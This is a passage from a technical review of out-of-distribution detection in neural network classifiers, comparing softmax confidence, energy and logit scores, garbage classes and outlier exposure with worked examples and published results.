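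The same filtering also causes failures. A network can discard any difference that doesn't help tell its own classes apart, so a training input and an outside input can end up with identical final-layer features. No score computed from the features, logits or probabilities can then separate them. Li and colleagues produced a case close to this by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95 percent accuracy, and then showing it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and even a score based on distance between features had an AUROC of only 53.7 percent.

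To estimate how much overlap matters, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on each of five image collections and tested it on the other four. They compared entropy with a score that estimates how common an input's final-layer features were in training. The score did better, which they attributed to two problems with entropy. Outside inputs can land in regions of high confidence, and ambiguous training inputs rightly have low confidence, which makes outside inputs harder to pick out. They attributed the score's remaining shortfall from 100 percent AUROC to overlap. The AUROC values are percentages, and the losses are percentage points.

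| Training data | AUROC of entropy | Loss from extrapolation and ambiguity | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

On average, overlap accounted for more lost points than extrapolation and ambiguity combined. This was true of the three colour photograph datasets but not of the digits or the clothing, so the average depends on the choice of datasets. The method also counts any weakness of the feature-based score as overlap, so the 7.4 points attributed to overlap are probably an overestimate.

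A more direct test by Li and colleagues shows that the features of ordinary and outside images overlap even in large networks. They trained a linear classifier on these features to tell the two kinds of image apart, using correct labels that no practical detector would have. With the largest version of DINOv2, its AUROC on photographs from classes absent from ImageNet was still more than five points below perfect. A more flexible classifier might have narrowed that gap.

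Broad training seems to reduce the overlap. When Pearce and colleagues adapted an ImageNet-trained network to satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or beans, entropy had a mean AUROC of 99.5 percent and the feature-based score was almost perfect. But these collections have little in common, and telling flowers from satellite images is easier than telling cats from dogs.

### Many scores of exactly one

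A softmax score can also fail through saturation, when confident outputs cluster just below one. In the worst case, they round to exactly one, as Jaeger and colleagues found in a vision transformer.

Pearce and colleagues avoid saturation by multiplying the logits by 0.1 before they compute the entropy. With two classes, leads of 20 and 30 points become 2 and 3 points, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.95, which any computer can store as different numbers. In their experiments, the scaling made no difference for the networks in the table and added 0.3 points on average for the adapted networks. Saturation can therefore be a large problem or none at all, depending on the network and on how the software stores numbers.

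Even without rounding, the remaining differences can be too small to be of much use. *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026) describes a network that marks the names of biomarkers in medical notes. The network gave "ER" a probability of 1 of being a biomarker in a note on breast cancer, where it stood for estrogen receptor, which is a biomarker. It gave "ER" a probability of 0.999 in a note on chest pain, where it stood for emergency room. The neighbouring words were more informative. In the breast cancer note, nearby words such as "positive" and "breast" also had small probabilities of belonging to a biomarker's name, while in the chest pain note no other nearby word did. A second model that used such patterns removed 50 to 90 percent of the false positives.

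### Doubt about the label and doubt about the origin

The failures described so far come from imperfect networks. Li and colleagues distinguish doubt about which class is right from doubt about whether any class is right, and this distinction would matter even for a perfect network.

Bayes' rule shows how much the softmax probability can differ from the probability that an input belongs to any of the classes. Suppose a classifier has learned from equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, and half of the pictures it now receives show other things. One picture shows a fluffy animal in poor light. It is equally likely among cats and dogs, and 100 times less likely among the other things. The classifier should give "cat" and "dog" 50 percent each, although the chance that the picture shows one of these animals is 99 percent. Another picture shows an airplane. It is very unlikely among cats, 1,000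 times less likely still among dogs, and a million times more likely among the other things than among cats. The right probability for "cat" is 99.9 percent if the only choices are cat and dog, but the chance that the picture shows either animal is about one in two million.

A threshold of 90 percent would reject the animal and accept the airplane, even though every probability here is exactly right. More photographs of cats and dogs wouldn't change that. The airplane's low probability under *both* classes would reveal it, but the division in softmax removes whatever the classes have in common, just as it cancels a constant added to all the logits.

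Li and colleagues looked for both errors in networks trained on ImageNet. Human annotators had identified many ImageNet photographs that show objects from more than one class. The networks' average uncertainty was much higher on these photographs than on other ImageNet photographs. Uncertainty separated these ambiguous photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60 percent, even though the ambiguous ones came from the dataset the networks were trained on.

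They also found outside images with little label uncertainty. On the "striped" category of a texture collection, the scores they tested did about as well as guessing. In a smaller experiment, a network trained on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. Across 14 networks and three sets of outside images, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95 percent of ImageNet's test images also accepted, on average, 66.5 percent of the outside images.

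A language experiment gave even worse results, but it is weaker evidence. A network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither was right 96.3 percent of the time. The confidence threshold that accepted 95 percent of its usual sentence pairs also accepted 95.6 percent of pairs from a collection drawn from image captions, so it detected the new source no better than chance. However, many of the confident answers may have been correct, because the caption collection uses the same three labels. The threshold accepted 82.6 percent of pairs of questions and Wikipedia sentences, which pose a different task.

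Another kind of doubt can be measured by how much predictions vary among networks that fit the training data equally well. Li and colleagues object that this variation shrinks as the training set grows, even though outside inputs can still occur. They tested this by estimating a range of plausible final layers for a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the range narrowed and detection got worse, until the method performed about as well as a single ordinary network.

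### How strong is the defence?

The case for the softmax baseline is that it works about as well as the alternatives. Li and colleagues themselves write that simple scores like it tend to match the state of the art, even on more sophisticated benchmarks. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested more advanced scores on a wide range of medical image collections, and none consistently beat the baseline at finding errors. Pearce and colleagues report that softmax detects outside inputs with AUROC values between 75 and 99 percent, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only one to five points.

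These results show that the score contains information about outside inputs. The argument from Bayes' rule means that the score is not guaranteed to detect them, but in practice unfamiliar pictures often activate a network's features weakly, which lowers the maximum probability. Better classifiers also tend to be better detectors. Li and colleagues plotted 54 networks and found that the baseline's AUROC generally rose with ImageNet accuracy, although the relation was looser above about 75 percent accuracy. Some of the best networks had an unusual advantage because they had seen the supposedly new classes earlier in training.

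However, performing as well as other scores doesn't show that softmax probability is reliable if those scores share its weakness. Li and colleagues found that the maximum logit, the energy score and entropy also accepted more than 60 percent of outside images on average. A good AUROC can hide such a high acceptance rate. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reported that the baseline's AUROC on one CIFAR-10 network averaged 90.9 percent over six sets of outside images, yet the threshold that kept 95 percent of ordinary images also accepted 51 percent of outside images.

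Standard tests also favour the baseline because they include few ambiguous inputs, as Mukhoti and colleagues pointed out. To keep ambiguous inputs, a user has to lower the threshold, which also admits more out-of-distribution inputs that the network classifies confidently. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their own datasets contain few ambiguous inputs, so their results don't contradict the experiment with ambiguous digits, in which entropy failed.

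Whether it is a mistake to reject an ambiguous input depends on the purpose. If the aim is to prevent wrong answers, as Jaeger and colleagues want, a low probability is a useful warning on a picture that could be either a cat or a dog, since the answer is wrong half the time. It is less useful on a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog, where either label might be acceptable.

Li and colleagues' objection that ambiguous inputs get low confidence therefore matters mainly when the aim is to find new classes, for example to send unknown insect species to a specialist. Their evidence that inputs from outside the known classes can get high confidence is a stronger objection. Every known label is wrong for an image from a new class, so a classifier that accepts such an image with near-certainty fails for either purpose.

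### Reading the logits before normalisation

Since softmax discards information, some detectors use the logits directly. The simplest takes the largest logit as the score. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found that this score beat earlier methods in all their large-scale tests, which included photographs with several labels and street scenes with unexpected objects. The energy score uses all the logits by taking the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Liu and colleagues call the negative of this quantity the energy, so a familiar input should have low energy.

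The link with the softmax probability is exact:

ln(maximum probability) = largest logit − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the largest logit is 5 and the log-sum-exp is 5.07. Their difference, −0.07, is the log of the maximum probability, 0.936. For logits of 0, −3 and −4, the two terms are 0 and 0.07, so the difference and the probability are the same. Liu and colleagues argue that both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the useful signal. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

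Thresholding the largest logit or the energy can also correct some errors on ambiguous inputs, because a picture that strongly resembles two known classes can pass the threshold.

The energy score's measured gains are uneven. On the CIFAR-10 network, it cut the share of outside images accepted at the chosen threshold from 51 to 33 percent, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9 to 91.9 percent. AUROC fell from 88.5 to 85.2 percent on textures and from 91.9 to 91.0 percent on house numbers, even though fewer of these images passed that threshold. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) found that energy also separated familiar from unfamiliar text requests better than softmax scores did, but some unfamiliar requests still passed the threshold.

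*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two CIFAR-100 images with maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998 but energy scores of 32.49 and 14.08. The network classified the first correctly and ranked the true class of the second only 27th. A single pair is weak evidence, and energy did worse than the maximum probability at finding errors on ImageNet in Shin and Kim's comparison. But the example fits a broader result in *Softmax Is Not Enough*, where the network returned a set of possible labels large enough to include the right one 95 percent of the time. Adding energy to three existing ways of building these sets reduced their average size, in one case from 8.2 labels to 6.2. For building these sets, energy seems to work better as an addition to the softmax output than as a replacement for it.

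It is also uncertain which part of the lost information matters. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that the average logit is often similar for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but familiar inputs have a higher maximum and lower values elsewhere. The paper proposes scoring an input by the gap between its largest logit and the average of the others. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the gap is 3.5. Adding 100 to every logit doesn't change it, so this score ignores the same constant as softmax does. Unlike the softmax probability, though, it doesn't flatten out as the gaps between logits grow. If the average logit is uninformative, the crowding of softmax scores near one may do more harm than the loss of the constant.

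Ordinary training does not ensure that the constant means anything. Liu and colleagues interpret energy as a guide to how common an input is in the training data. But the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so adding the same amount to all of an input's logits leaves the loss unchanged, even if that amount differs from input to input. Two networks could therefore have the same probabilities everywhere and rank the same inputs differently by energy. Experiments show that energy often works, but this depends on how networks happen to learn and may not hold for another network.

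Logits don't solve the problem of distance either. In the earlier table, the largest logit rose from 4 to 20 as the input moved away from the training data, so a threshold on it would treat the most distant input as the most familiar. Energy behaves the same way whenever the largest slope is positive. And if a dog has the same final-layer features as a cat, it also has the same logits and energy. To distinguish them, the network would have to learn features that differ between cats and dogs, but training without dogs does little to encourage this.

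## What does a garbage class learn from outside data?

A garbage class gives a network examples of what to reject. The network's builders collect outlier data, such as photographs of things outside the known classes, and train the network to recognise them as a separate class. If the outliers include dogs, this training encourages a cat classifier to learn features that differ between cats and dogs.

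The procedure changes little in ordinary training. A classifier with K known classes gets one more output, number K+1, and every outlier gets the label K+1, whatever it shows. The network then trains on both sets with cross-entropy, the usual loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If p_y is the probability of the correct known class and g is the probability of the garbage class, training minimises

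average of −ln p_y over the known examples + average of −ln g over the outliers

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, trained image classifiers this way. They added 100,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images, a huge collection of small photographs, to the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 training set. For text classifiers, they used Wikipedia passages as outliers. The loss adds no setting to tune. The trained classifier rejects an input when g exceeds a chosen threshold.

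Suppose during training the network mistakes a teapot for a cat, with probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.04 for "dog", 0.01 for "rabbit" and 0.05 for garbage. The gradient of the loss pushes the garbage logit up with a strength of 0.95, which is one minus the garbage probability. It pushes the other three logits down with strengths of 0.90, 0.04 and 0.01. Training on an outlier therefore mostly lowers the logit of the known class the network mistook it for. The gradient also passes back through the earlier layers and changes the features they compute.

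### From a fixed node to a trained class

The idea goes back at least to *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures* (Matan, Kiang and colleagues, 1990). According to Dhamija and colleagues, Matan and colleagues added a constant term, exp(α), to the denominator of the softmax function. This is equivalent to adding an output whose logit stays fixed at α during training. Matan and colleagues interpreted this output as "none of the above".

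The extra term makes the softmax probabilities depend on the overall size of the logits. Ordinary softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.936 whether the cat, dog and rabbit logits are 5, 2 and 1 or 0, −3 and −4. With α = 2, the first set gives "cat" 0.89 and "none of the above" 0.04, while the second gives "cat" 0.12 and "none of the above" 0.87. When α is fixed, the probability of the extra output depends only on the sum of the exponentiated logits, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the energy score. But this design uses no outside data, and nothing in training pushes the logits of an unfamiliar input below α. Dhamija and colleagues describe the garbage class as an extension in which the network learns a suitable α for each input.

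Bromley and Denker (1993) trained with outside examples in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*. The approach later became standard in object detection, the task of finding and naming the objects in a photograph. In *Fast R-CNN* (2015), the network takes a photograph and a list of regions that may contain an object, and classifies each region into one of K object classes or a catch-all "background" class. *CRAFT Objects from Images* (2016) explains that the background class is needed because many of the proposed regions contain only background or are badly placed. It also notes that background regions usually make up a large share of the training samples, which leaves the network better at learning differences between categories than variation within one.

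A detector's background class is easier to learn than a general "none of these" class. Dhamija and colleagues point out that on the standard detection benchmarks, the background regions in the test photographs are like those in training. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how a background class handles new kinds of input. Dhamija and colleagues knew of no earlier formal test on classes absent from the outlier data.

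*Universum Prescription* (2015) assigned all unlabelled data to an extra "dustbin" class to make a classifier generalise better, rather than to reject inputs.

### What the ideal network outputs

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived what a garbage-class network would output if it minimised its expected loss perfectly. Take all the training inputs that are identical to some input x, and suppose that a share q of them are outliers. If the network gives the garbage class a probability g, the average loss from separating outliers from known examples is

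−q ln g − (1 − q) ln(1 − g)

The slope of this expression with respect to g is −q/g + (1 − q)/(1 − g), which is zero only when g = q. The best garbage probability is therefore the share of such inputs that came from the outlier data. Bayes' rule gives this share as

g(x) = b · p(x | outlier) / (a · p(x | known) + b · p(x | outlier))

Here a and b are the proportions of known examples and outliers in training, and the two p terms measure how common x is within each set. The known classes divide the remaining probability:

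pₖ(x) = (1 − g(x)) · P(k | x, known)

The last factor is the probability that an ideal K-class classifier would give to class k. Dividing the known-class outputs by 1 − g recovers it, so a garbage-class network still contains an ordinary classifier.

These formulas address the problem with softmax that we saw by applying Bayes' rule to the cat-dog classifier. In that example, a fluffy animal in poor light was equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and ordinary softmax would give an airplane a 99.9 percent probability of being a cat. Suppose the outliers make up half the training data and are a fair sample of everything else the classifier will receive. For the fluffy animal, the ideal network gives the garbage class a probability of 0.01 and "cat" and "dog" 0.495 each. For the airplane, it gives the garbage class a probability of almost one. The garbage output therefore measures doubt about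 whether any class is right, separately from doubt about which one.

If the ideal network is just a detector combined with a classifier, one could also train the two separately. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a detector and classifier trained as separate networks against a pair that shared every layer except the last. They used OpenImages, a large photograph collection, as outlier data, and set the threshold to accept 95 percent of images from the known data. The separate networks accepted an average of 21.4 percent of outside images when the known data was CIFAR-10 and 41.9 percent when it was CIFAR-100. The pair with shared layers accepted 16.1 and 33.1 percent.

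The experiment also shows that outside data can change a network's features. The shared classifier's own loss never used the outliers, but with maximum softmax probability alone as the score, it accepted only 29.3 percent of outside images on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.0 percent for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 the rates were nearly the same, at 67.2 and 67.6 percent, so outside data does not always improve the ordinary softmax score.

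### How the training mix changes the number

The garbage probability depends on how many outliers the network is trained on. Suppose a picture is four times as common among the known examples as among the outliers. If the training set has equal numbers of both, a well-calibrated network gives the picture a garbage probability of 20%. With four times as many outliers as known examples, that rises to 50%.

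| Known examples per outlier in training | Ideal garbage probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 |

The picture and its resemblance to the two sets are the same in every row. Giving the outlier part of the loss more weight has the same effect as adding outliers. A garbage probability of 0.20 is therefore calibrated only if the mix of inputs in use matches the mix in training. If the network trained on equal numbers from the two sets, but only one in 100 inputs in use is an outlier, the right garbage probability for this picture is about 0.0025.

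If the real mix is known, the correction is simple, because the logarithm of the odds g/(1 − g) contains the mix as a separate term, ln(b/a). *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020) uses this correction with several networks, each of which specialises in some of a dataset's classes and treats the rest as one reject class. The reject class would have far more examples than any other, so each network trains on only a fraction of its reject examples. Afterwards, the method adds the logarithm of the undersampling ratio to the reject logit. If a network trained on one in five of its reject examples, the correction is ln 5, or about 1.61, which would raise a reject probability of 0.20 to 0.56.

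Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that changing the proportion of outliers in the training data changes every value of an ideal garbage output g but not how it ranks inputs, so the AUROC and the FPR95 stay the same. However, a fixed cut-off such as g = 0.5 can then divide the inputs differently. A threshold chosen on one network's scores may therefore be wrong for a network trained with more outliers, even if both rank inputs equally well.

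Taking the network's most probable output is also sensitive to the mix, and it tends to reject ambiguous pictures because their probability is split among the known classes, while there is only one garbage class. If g is 0.4 and "cat" and "dog" have 0.3 each, this rule rejects the picture even though the network gives a 60 percent chance that it shows a known animal.

### Two scores from one network

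Bitterwolf and colleagues describe two confidence scores that one can read from a garbage-class network. The first is one minus the garbage probability, which Thulasidasan and colleagues use in effect when they put a threshold on g. In the ideal network it is the probability that the input came from the known data. The second is the largest known-class probability:

largest known-class probability = (1 − g) · (largest class probability of an ideal K-class classifier)

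This score is high only if the input is familiar *and* its class is clear. The fluffy animal scores 0.99 by the first measure and 0.495 by the second.

The choice between the largest known-class probability and one minus the garbage probability depends partly on the system's purpose. In an ideal network, the largest known-class probability is the chance that the network's answer is right, counting every answer to an outlier as wrong, so it is the natural score for someone who wants to stop wrong answers from any cause. Biologists looking for insects of unknown species would prefer one minus the garbage probability, because a blurred specimen that could be either of two known species can have a low largest known-class probability without belonging to an unknown species.

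The choice also depends on how well the outlier data represent later outside inputs. If both come from the same distribution, one minus the garbage probability is the best possible score for detecting outside inputs. If not, the other score can be better because it also uses the classifier, which depends less on the choice of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested both scores on networks trained with OpenImages as outliers. The table gives the percentage of outside images accepted at the threshold that keeps 95 percent of ordinary ones, so lower is better.

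| Outside images | CIFAR-10 network, 1 − g | CIFAR-10 network, largest known class | CIFAR-100 network, 1 − g | CIFAR-100 network, largest known class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages test set | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| House numbers | 2.4 | 7.5 | 11.6 | 37.1 |
| Tiny Images | 56.4 | 44.6 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| The other CIFAR collection | 72.0 | 55.2 | 93.9 | 84.5 |

One minus the garbage probability was the better score on new pictures from the outliers' own source, as the theory predicts, and on house numbers. The largest known-class probability was better on Tiny Images and on the other CIFAR collection, whose pictures look much like the known ones. The garbage output of the CIFAR-100 network was nearly useless against CIFAR-10 photographs, accepting close to the 95 percent that a score with no information would accept. An ordinary network that had never seen an outlier accepted 80.6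 percent of them, fewer than either score from the network trained with outliers. The formula for g allows for this failure, because the ideal garbage probability is low for a photograph from one CIFAR collection that resembles the other collection more than it resembles OpenImages.

The two scores were almost equal on average across five combinations of known and outlier data, at 19.3 percent for one minus the garbage probability and 19.6 percent for the largest known-class probability. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the largest known-class probability as safer when nobody knows what the outside inputs will look like.

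Using it has a drawback, though, because its ranking of pictures depends on the mix of known examples and outliers in training, even in an ideal network. Suppose picture A is four times as common among the known examples as among the outliers, and an ideal classifier for the known classes gives its top class a probability of 0.95. Picture B is 40 times as common among the known examples, but its top class gets only 0.60. With equal numbers of known examples and outliers, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.59. With ten outliers per known example, A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.48. Training with a larger share of outliers makes the ranking depend more on how familiar a picture is and less on how clear its class is.

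### Closing off the known classes

A theorem by Hein and colleagues implies that the regions an ordinary ReLU network assigns to its known classes extend to infinity. Vernekar and colleagues explain that adding a garbage class can make these regions bounded. Far enough along any ray, the logit with the largest slope is the highest. If that is always the garbage logit, the network assigns every distant input to the garbage class.

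In the earlier example of a ray, the cat logit had a slope of 2 and a constant of 0. If we add a garbage logit with a slope of 3 and a constant of −10, it is far below the others close to the data. It equals the cat logit at α = 10, where both are 20. At α = 20 the garbage logit is 50 and the cat logit is 40, which gives a garbage probability of 0.99995. If the garbage logit's slope were only 1.5, it would always stay below the cat logit, and the probability of "cat" would still approach 1.

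Vernekar and colleagues tested whether training produces the steeper slope. Their two known classes were clusters of points in a plane, and they placed the training outliers close around each cluster. They then tested the network on points from across a square 100 units wide. It assigned the points outside the clusters to the garbage class, including those far from any training outlier. A network trained to give flat probabilities on the same outliers was confident about many distant points.

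Training is not guaranteed to make the garbage class enclose the known classes. The result depends on how completely the outliers surround the known data, and if they leave a gap, a known class could extend outwards through it. Outliers can easily surround two clusters in a plane, but a CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and no collection of photographs can cover every direction around the known classes.

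Rashid and colleagues obtain a guarantee by changing the formula for the garbage logit. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the final-layer features. Their garbage logit is a weighted sum of the *squared* features, with positive weights, so it eventually overtakes any logit that grows in proportion to the features. Suppose a single feature has the value t, the cat logit is 2t and the garbage logit is 0.01t². At t = 100, the cat logit is 200 and the garbage logit is 100. The two are equal at t = 200, and at t = 300 the garbage logit is 900 and the cat logit is 600. For ReLU networks, they prove that the garbage class has the largest logit far enough away in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the features. The learned weights determine how far is enough. The proof doesn't depend on which outliers the network trained on, but it doesn't cover closer inputs. For an unfamiliar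 photograph with ordinary pixel values, the network still relies on what it learned from the outliers.

### One region for everything unknown

Dhamija and colleagues object that a garbage class requires the features of all unknown inputs, even those that resemble a known class, to lie in one region of feature space. The geometry supports this objection, because every logit, including the garbage logit, is a weighted sum of the final-layer features plus a constant. The feature vectors for which the garbage logit is largest therefore satisfy K linear inequalities, one for each known class, and form a single convex region. The network can reject teapots, airplanes and unfamiliar insects only if its earlier layers map all of them into that region. Dhamija and colleagues also suggest that learning features for unknown inputs may use up capacity that the network needs for the known classes.

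In one experiment, a network learned to classify digits, with letters as its garbage class, and was then tested on Devanagari characters. The network had only two final-layer features, so each input can be plotted as a point. Most of the Devanagari characters landed in the garbage region, but many overlapped with the digits near the origin, where all probabilities are fairly low. Others landed far out among the digits, where the network assigned them a known class with high probability.

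The garbage class still helped a good deal. With thresholds set to accept 1 percent of the Devanagari characters, the network with a garbage class accepted and correctly classified 75 percent of the digits, compared with 8 percent for an ordinary network. The two-feature design also exaggerates the crowding, because eleven classes have to share a plane. In a larger network with 1,024 features, the garbage class did better than one of the paper's two proposed replacements at the strictest thresholds.

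In reply, Thulasidasan and colleagues accepted that, in theory, the garbage class might capture only inputs whose features align with its weight vector and miss many others. They tested networks on house numbers, two collections of scenes, small photographs of other objects, and random noise. When the known classes came from CIFAR-10, one minus the garbage probability had an AUROC of at least 99.5 percent on all five datasets. With CIFAR-100, its AUROC ranged from 87.7 percent on house numbers to 99.7 percent on noise, compared with 78.5 to 87.9 percent for the maximum probability of an ordinary network.

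These results answer the practical objection that one output can't cover very different kinds of input. The network learned to send most house numbers and most scenery to the same region, though the two have little in common. The results don't refute the geometric claim, because an input lands in the garbage region only if the earlier layers map it there, and the network learned that mapping from one particular collection of outliers. A broad collection such as Tiny Images gives it many kinds of example to learn from.

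The squared features of Rashid and colleagues also loosen the geometric constraint. With them, each known class can score higher than the garbage class only inside an ellipsoid in feature space. The classifier assigns everything outside these ellipsoids to the garbage class, so unknown inputs no longer have to lie on one side of the known ones.

### Inputs unlike both sets

The formula for g compares two densities, so the result can be misleading when both are tiny. Suppose the outliers for the cat-dog classifier were all flowers, and the airplane picture is ten times less common among flowers than among the known examples, cats and dogs together. With equal numbers of known examples and outliers, the ideal network gives the garbage class about 9 percent and "cat" about 91 percent, even though the airplane looks like neither a cat nor a flower. The output reflects only which of the two sets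 the picture resembles more. Ordinary softmax compares the known classes with one another in the same way, and a garbage class adds one more candidate to the comparison without measuring how familiar the input is in absolute terms.

If an input could not occur in either set, both densities are zero and the formula is undefined. A real network still produces an output, but the derivation does not constrain it. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore advise choosing outlier data whose distribution covers every possible input. Uniform random noise meets this condition in theory, since it could produce any image. In practice, a sample of noise will never contain anything like a teapot, so a network trained to tell cats from noise learns little about teapots. Bitterwolf and colleagues also warn that a real network may approach the ideal output extremely slowly as the training data grow.

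*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), which trained a classifier of house numbers with CIFAR-10 photographs as the garbage class, made the related objection that modelling outside data explicitly can make a network overfit to the particular outliers it trained on. Thulasidasan and colleagues saw no sign of this across their image tests as a whole, but some of their results varied widely. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, with Wikipedia text as outliers, detected restaurant reviews with an AUROC of 99.7 percent but short descriptions of images with only 70.7 percent. For random noise, one type of CIFAR-100 network averaged 99.7 percent over five training runs with little variation, while another averaged 90.0 percent with a standard deviation of 11.8 points.

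## Is a garbage class better than training for flat probabilities?

Outlier exposure uses the same kind of outside data as a garbage class but adds no output. It trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when the input is an outlier. A low maximum softmax probability can then mean either that the input belongs to none of the known classes or that the network is unsure which one it belongs to. Results published between 2018 and 2021 disagreed about which method was better. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both in the same way, the two methods detected outside images about equally well on average. However, a garbage class gives the network a separate output for inputs that belong to no known class, so they can be distinguished from inputs that are hard to assign to one.

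### Training for an even spread

Hendrycks and colleagues start from an ordinary classifier with K classes and minimise

average of −ln p_y over the known examples + λ · average of −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ over the outliers

The first part is the usual loss. The second, the outlier part, is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output, weighted by λ. With three classes, the outlier part is lowest, at ln 3 or about 1.10, when each class gets a probability of one third. If the network gives an image of a teapot probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for "rabbit", the outlier part is about 2.18. Its gradient pushes the cat logit down with a strength of 0.57 and the dog and rabbit logits up with strengths of 0.25 and 0.31. Training with a garbage class would push all three logits down and the garbage logit up.

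Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, so that the outlier training hardly affected classification accuracy. In most experiments they trained a finished classifier further with the outliers, for ten passes through the data with images and two with text. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for detecting outside inputs from datasets that the networks had not trained on. Both columns use the maximum softmax probability as the score.

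| Known data | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places scenes | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| Questions, by type | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| Film reviews | 61.6 | 89.3 |

Outside data clearly helps, even without an extra output. The dispute is about whether the extra output would have helped more.

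### Short feature vectors for unknown inputs

Dhamija and colleagues proposed nearly the same training method in 2018 with their entropic open-set loss, which equals the outlier exposure loss with λ fixed at 1. A garbage class forces all unknown inputs into one region of feature space, and they wanted to avoid this. Training for flat probabilities lets an unknown input share features with a known class as long as those features are weak.

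Suppose the last layer has no added constants, so that each logit is only a weighted sum of the final-layer features. If all the features are zero, all the logits are zero and the probabilities are equal. A feature vector at right angles to every class's weight vector also gives equal logits, but a small change to it can quickly favour one class. Dhamija and colleagues therefore designed a second loss, called objectosphere, which also controls the length |z| of the feature vector. It adds these penalties to the entropic open-set loss:

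for a known example: λ · max(ξ − |z|, 0)²

for an outlier: λ · |z|²

Here ξ is the minimum feature length for a known example. If ξ is 50, a digit with a length of 40 adds a penalty of 100λ, and a digit with a length of 60 adds none. A letter used as an outlier adds 9λ if its length is 3. The user must choose both ξ and λ, and Dhamija and colleagues suggest tuning them on outside classes held back from training.

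Ordinary training already makes the features of unfamiliar inputs shorter. In Dhamija and colleagues' digit classifier, the average feature length was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for Devanagari characters. The entropic open-set loss changed these averages to 50.1 and 1.5, and the objectosphere loss changed them to 76.8 and 2.2. The average entropy on Devanagari characters rose from 0.32 nats to 1.98 with the first loss and 2.03 with the second, close to the ten-class maximum of 2.30. Because feature length, |z|, helps distinguish unfamiliar inputs, one can also multiply the softmax probability by it to get the score.

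### What the ideal outlier exposure network outputs

As with the garbage class, one can work out the output that would minimise the loss perfectly. Call the ideal probability that an input came from the known data its familiarity, f. This is one minus the ideal garbage probability. The average loss for the input is then

−f Σₖ P(k | x, known) ln pₖ − (1 − f) Σₖ (1/K) ln pₖ

Each ln pₖ appears twice. Collecting the terms gives it a total weight of f · P(k | x, known) + (1 − f)/K. These K weights add up to one, and a sum of this form is lowest when the probabilities equal the weights. So the ideal output, which Bitterwolf and colleagues derived, is

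pₖ(x) = f · P(k | x, known) + (1 − f)/K

If m is the top class probability of an ideal K-class classifier, outlier exposure ideally gives a maximum softmax probability of f · m + (1 − f)/K. An ideal garbage-class network assigns f · m to its most probable known class and 1 − f to its garbage class. The outlier exposure score is therefore the probability that the top known class would have if the garbage probability were divided equally among the known classes. Setting λ above or below 1 changes f in the same way as adding or removing outliers.

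The equal division can change which of two inputs looks safer. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs receives two pictures. Picture A almost certainly shows a cat or a dog, but which one is unclear. Picture B is equally likely to be a cat or an outlier, and is certainly not a dog.

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Top class probability | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| One minus the garbage probability | 0.90 | 0.50 |
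| Largest known-class probability | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Both garbage-class scores rank A above B, but outlier exposure reverses the order. If every answer to an outlier counts as wrong, the answer "cat" for B has a 50 percent chance of being right. Outlier exposure's score of 0.75 overstates that chance because "cat" also receives half of the probability that B is an outlier.

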